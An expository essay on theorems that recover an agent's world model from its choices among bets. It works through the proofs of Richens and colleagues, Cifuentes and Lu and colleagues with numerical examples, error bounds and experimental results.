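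Partial observability shows the need for the more general definition of a world model that Cifuentes hopes to find. The present definition uses transition probabilities between given states. Nayebi instead counts as a predictive world model any internal mechanism that determines the probabilities of tests, at least approximately. If every state has its own observation, this covers the present definition, because the probability of seeing s' after taking a in s is then P(s'|s, a). But for a blind agent the predictive model is trivial, even if the agent's bets encode every hidden transition. A definition that handles both cases would probably have to specify which questions can be answered using the model, and the agent's goals could determine those questions. Nayebi writes on LessWrong that no theorem can guarantee that an agent makes distinctions its goals never test.

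Hidden states also raise the problem of which variables to use. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind could use concepts that humans can't express. Levine describes two initial approaches. Wentworth and Lorell's "natural latents" are conditions under which such a translation must exist, and Eisenstat's "condensation" studies how an agent's concepts emerge from its predictions. Margot Stakenborg, another Dovetail fellow, has been working on formalizing world models and plans to write about when two theories are equivalent.

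A general definition must also specify whether a false model counts. Levine gives the example of a delivery drone whose map marks a highway as its destination. The drone plans with a model, but the present definition requires the recovered probabilities to be close to the true ones, so its model doesn't qualify. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent is δ-optimal according to its own model instead of the real environment, their procedure recovers that model. Defining world models this way may suit blind agents better, since their probabilities wouldn't have to match facts they can't observe.

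It is also unclear what an outsider could inspect to recover the model. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) recovers an environment's dynamics from an agent's Q-values (its estimates of the future reward from each action), but does not cover partially observable environments.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a World Model?* (2025) seeks criteria that are broadly applicable, scientific and nontrivial. The blind agent is a hard case for nontriviality. It could follow a table of correct opening moves and then act randomly, and it would still contain a world model under the present definition. To exclude it, a definition would have to require more than recoverable probabilities, for example that the agent can use them to achieve goals not in the table.

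## How many goals an agent must be good at

The theorems so far require an agent to be δ-optimal for every goal up to some depth, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. In the five-state row, a requirement combines one of three operators with a subset of the ten state-action pairs, so there are 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 possible requirements and about 29 billion sequences of three requirements. A goal can join any selection of these sequences, so the number of goals of depth 3 has almost nine billion digits. Cifuentes's last theorem requires competence only at goals that join two sequences. The number of these goals grows singly exponentially with depth, and at depth 3 in the row it is about 4 × 10²⁰.

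Both proofs use only a small fraction of these goals. The original proof needs about n of them per transition, though Richens and colleagues point out that a binary search would need far fewer. The new proof also needs a number of goals proportional to n, but each goal is smaller. For 20 visits, a goal in the original proof joins 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sequences, of which 77,520 have exactly seven hits. A goal with two alternatives has a length proportional to n. How much this helps depends on how the agent receives its goals. In English, "at most seven hits in twenty visits" is short, and the formal goal is long only because this fragment of temporal logic has no way to count.

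### Two sequences per goal

Theorem 4 covers deterministic agents in fully observed environments. If the agent is optimal for all goals of depth 2n+1 and width 2, an outsider can recover every transition probability with an error of order log n / n. The same rate holds if the agent is only δ-optimal, with δ < 1/2, but the goals must then extend to depth 6n+1. Cifuentes remarks that the limit on δ is there only to simplify the proof.

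The observer again offers two bets that begin with different actions. To win one, the agent must visit (s, a) r times and land in s' every time. The best policy does this with probability pʳ. To win the other, it must visit (s, a) m times and never land in s', which has probability (1−p)ᵐ at best. (The paper appears to swap the labels of the two sequences. This is harmless, because it only exchanges p and 1−p.)

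If an optimal agent bets on the hits, then pʳ ≥ (1−p)ᵐ. Taking logarithms gives r/m ≤ α, where α = log(1−p)/log p. If it bets on the misses, r/m ≥ α. Each bet therefore gives a lower or upper bound on α, equal to the fraction r/m that the observer has chosen. Since α rises with p, bounds on α give bounds on p.

The observer first tests one hit against one miss, which shows whether p is above 1/2. If it is, the observer swaps hits and misses and estimates 1−p instead. The observer next tests one hit against n misses. If the agent prefers the misses, p is at most about (log n)/n, and the observer estimates p as zero. Otherwise p is at least 1/(n+1), and the observer keeps m = n and raises r until the agent switches to the misses. This places α between two neighbouring multiples of 1/n.

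The last step is to convert this into a range for p. The slope of α is at least 1/|log p|, which is at least 1/log(n+1) for every p that is still possible. A gap of 1/n in α therefore corresponds to a gap of at most log(n+1)/n in p, half the bound Cifuentes gives. For any fixed p the error falls as 1/n, and the logarithm comes from transitions with p close to 1/n.

Suppose p = 0.2, m = 20 and the agent is optimal. The chance of 20 misses in a row is 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.0115, which is between 0.2³ = 0.008 and 0.2² = 0.04. So the agent prefers two hits to 20 misses, but prefers 20 misses to three hits. This places α between 0.10 and 0.15, and p between about 0.165 and 0.209. An observer who uses the midpoint of that last range as an estimate of p is off by at most 0.022.

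At the same depth, the original formula allows an error of 0.089, but the original method is much more accurate than that when the agent is optimal. The median number of hits in 20 visits is 4, so the estimate would be exactly right at 4/20, and the error could never exceed 1/n = 0.05. So for optimal agents, Theorem 4 allows narrower goals but doesn't make the estimate converge faster.

The theorem probably also holds for agents that randomize or can't see the full state, because the earlier arguments about those cases apply to these two bets too.

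### The price of improbable goals

When the agent isn't optimal, Theorem 4 converges faster than the original method. In the original method, raising k by one changes the two chances by only about 1/√n near the median, so a δ-optimal agent can switch too early or too late by a number of steps that grows as √n. In the new method, each extra hit multiplies the chance of success by p. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.45, the agent can misplace the switch by at most 0.37 of a step, however large n is.

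The table gives the largest error that such an agent can cause under each method, calculated from the binomial distribution and the formulas above.

| n | Chance of n misses in a row | Largest error, original method | Largest error, two sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.02 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ | 0.0035 | 0.0003 |

The second column shows the drawback of this accuracy. In the original proof, the two chances add up to one, so the better bet always wins at least half the time. Here both bets can be very unlikely to win, yet the agent must still rank them correctly, because δ-optimality is relative to the best achievable chance. With n = 100, an agent that bets on 15 hits has a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ instead of the 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ it would have with the better bet. A million attempts would almost certainly not reveal the difference, but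 it counts as a shortfall of 84%.

Cifuentes describes the agents in Theorem 4 as less general and less powerful than those in the original theorem. This is correct at any given depth, since an agent that is δ-optimal for all goals is also δ-optimal for the narrow ones. But the formulas suggest that the goals in the new proof are harder to be good at than those in the old one. For example, an agent might plan perfectly but believe p is 0.22 when it is 0.20. With 100 visits, its worst choice in the original procedure falls 47% short of the best achievable probability. In the new procedure, it bets on 16 hits when 100 misses are about 30 times as likely, so it falls 97% short. The original theorem's conditions allow a shortfall of 47%, but Theorem 4 as stated excludes an agent with a shortfall of 97%.

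It is also hard to see how an agent could learn to rank such bets by trial and error. A success that comes once in five billion attempts is too rare for a training process to learn from or for an evaluator to measure. The agent would have to calculate the chances from shorter experiences, so assuming that it can rank the bets is close to assuming that it has a model. The narrow goals are simpler to write down, but competence at them is a stronger and less testable assumption than one might expect from their number.

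### Goals that reveal nothing

The kind of goal matters more than the number of goals. The five-state row has 1,024 goals that the agent must achieve on the next step, one for each set of state-action pairs. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be optimal for all of them without revealing anything about any transition probability. But about twenty of the two-sequence goals are enough to estimate p = 0.2 to within 0.022.

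Their proof starts from the fact that an agent with one-step goals needs only a table of the best action for each starting state and target set. They then imagine an environment in which all actions have the same effect, so every table is optimal, whatever the probabilities are. An observer who sees only the table therefore cannot rule out any value of P(s'|s, a).

The example is extreme, and an observer who knew that the actions had different effects would learn something from the table. If the agent chooses R over L for the goal "be at s₁ on the next step", then R is at least as likely as L to lead there. But such comparisons only rank the actions and don't give the size of any probability. To measure p, the observer has to use goals that attach different outcomes to different opening actions. The shortest two-sequence goal, one hit against one miss, does this at depth 3 and lets the observer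 tell whether p is above or below 1/2.

### Extracting a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues used goals of this narrow kind in their experiment before Theorem 4. Their simplified procedure compares pⁿ with (1−p)ᵐ, or pᵐ with (1−p)ⁿ, and raises m until the agent switches. They say it is easier to implement than the method in their proof but has weaker error bounds. However, Cifuentes proved an error bound of order log n / n for nearly the same procedure.

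In the randomly generated environment, each state-action pair had at most five possible outcomes. Each agent learned a model from a random walk of between 500 and 10,000 steps, then planned with that model. Richens and colleagues trained ten agents for each length of walk. The extraction procedure had no access to the agents' models and worked only from their choices. This is a selection of the mean errors they report:

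| Depth setting | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

For scale, when a state-action pair has five possible outcomes, their probabilities average 0.2. More training reduces the error at every depth, but increasing the depth beyond about 100 doesn't reduce it further. By then the procedure has presumably recovered the agent's own model, including mistakes that further questions can't correct.

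The choice of goals may help explain why every agent failed completely at some of them. If an error of 0.02 in one probability can cut an agent's chance of success by 97%, an agent whose model was learned from a few thousand steps will fail almost completely at many goals. Extraction still works because it depends on which bet the agent prefers. Even when both bets are hopeless and the agent picks the wrong one, its choice shows roughly what it believes about p. The experiment therefore supports the extraction method better than it supports the theorem's assumption that the agent is competent at every goal. It also provides little evidence about model-free agents, because every agent in it had an explicit model to extract.

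### Certifying one transition at a time

Lu and colleagues drop the assumption that an agent is generally competent and ask which individual transitions it knows. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar idea for robots in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*. They prove that an agent that achieves a limited set of intents, such as picking up blocks, must have a partial world model.

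Lu and colleagues test a transition by offering the agent a choice between exactly r hits in n visits and exactly r+1 hits, for every r from 0 to n−1. If the agent's shortfall on these goals is at most δ, each answer limits p. Suppose p = 0.2, n = 20 and δ = 0.1. An agent that knows p prefers four hits to three, and four to five. Its answers put p between 0.175 and 0.258, with an estimate of 4.5/21, or about 0.214. The observer certifies the transition because the true value, 0.2, lies inside this range. If the agent believed p was 0.4, its answers would imply a range from 0.36 to 0.45, and the transition would fail the test.

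For a certified transition and δ < 1/2, the error is at most

1/(2(n+1)(1−2δ)) + δp(1−p)/(1−2δ).

With n = 100, δ = 0.01 and p = 0.5, the new bound is 0.008, compared with 0.050 from the original formula. But its second term doesn't shrink as n grows. Neighbouring numbers of hits have nearly equal chances, so an agent with some slack can misplace its switch by a number of steps proportional to n. For δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, the new bound never falls below 0.031, and the original bound is tighter after about 243 visits. The new bound is therefore most useful for agents that are very good at moderately long goals.

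The goals are also wide again. The choice between three and four hits in 20 visits joins 5,985 sequences.

A larger drawback is that the observer must already know the transition probability, or have a good estimate from a simulator or recorded data. The procedure can therefore audit an agent, but it can't do what Richens and colleagues had in mind, which was to extract a model of an environment that nobody has modelled. Lu and colleagues argue that some outside check is unavoidable, because an incompetent agent's choices may look competent in a different environment. They prove that any model in which those choices look competent must be wrong about at least one transition. Their check covers only the agent's opening choices, so an agent that chose the right bets and then failed to carry them out would also pass.

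Few transitions passed the stricter tests. Lu and colleagues trained ten agents on random walks of 4,000 steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and tested 100 transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. These are the shares that passed:

| δ | n = 25 | n = 100 | n = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.0% | 7.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.10 | 46.0% | 29.2% | 24.7% |

The certified transitions had much smaller errors than the rest, but the test almost guarantees this, because the estimate and the true value must both lie in the range that the agent's answers imply. In an Atari-based environment with 100 states, the reported mean error for δ = 0.01 rises from 0.028 at n = 10 to 0.053 at n = 100, where the theorem's maximum error for a certified transition is 0.008. If the theorem is right, those averages must include uncertified transitions.

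An experiment in a 625-state maze gives better evidence that certification is useful, because the agent had to act. Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at certified transitions, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed the test. The agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door by near-optimal routes, but on the pen-and-paper task it behaved erratically and often got stuck in loops. The experiment compared only one pair of tasks, and the agent again planned with an explicit model.
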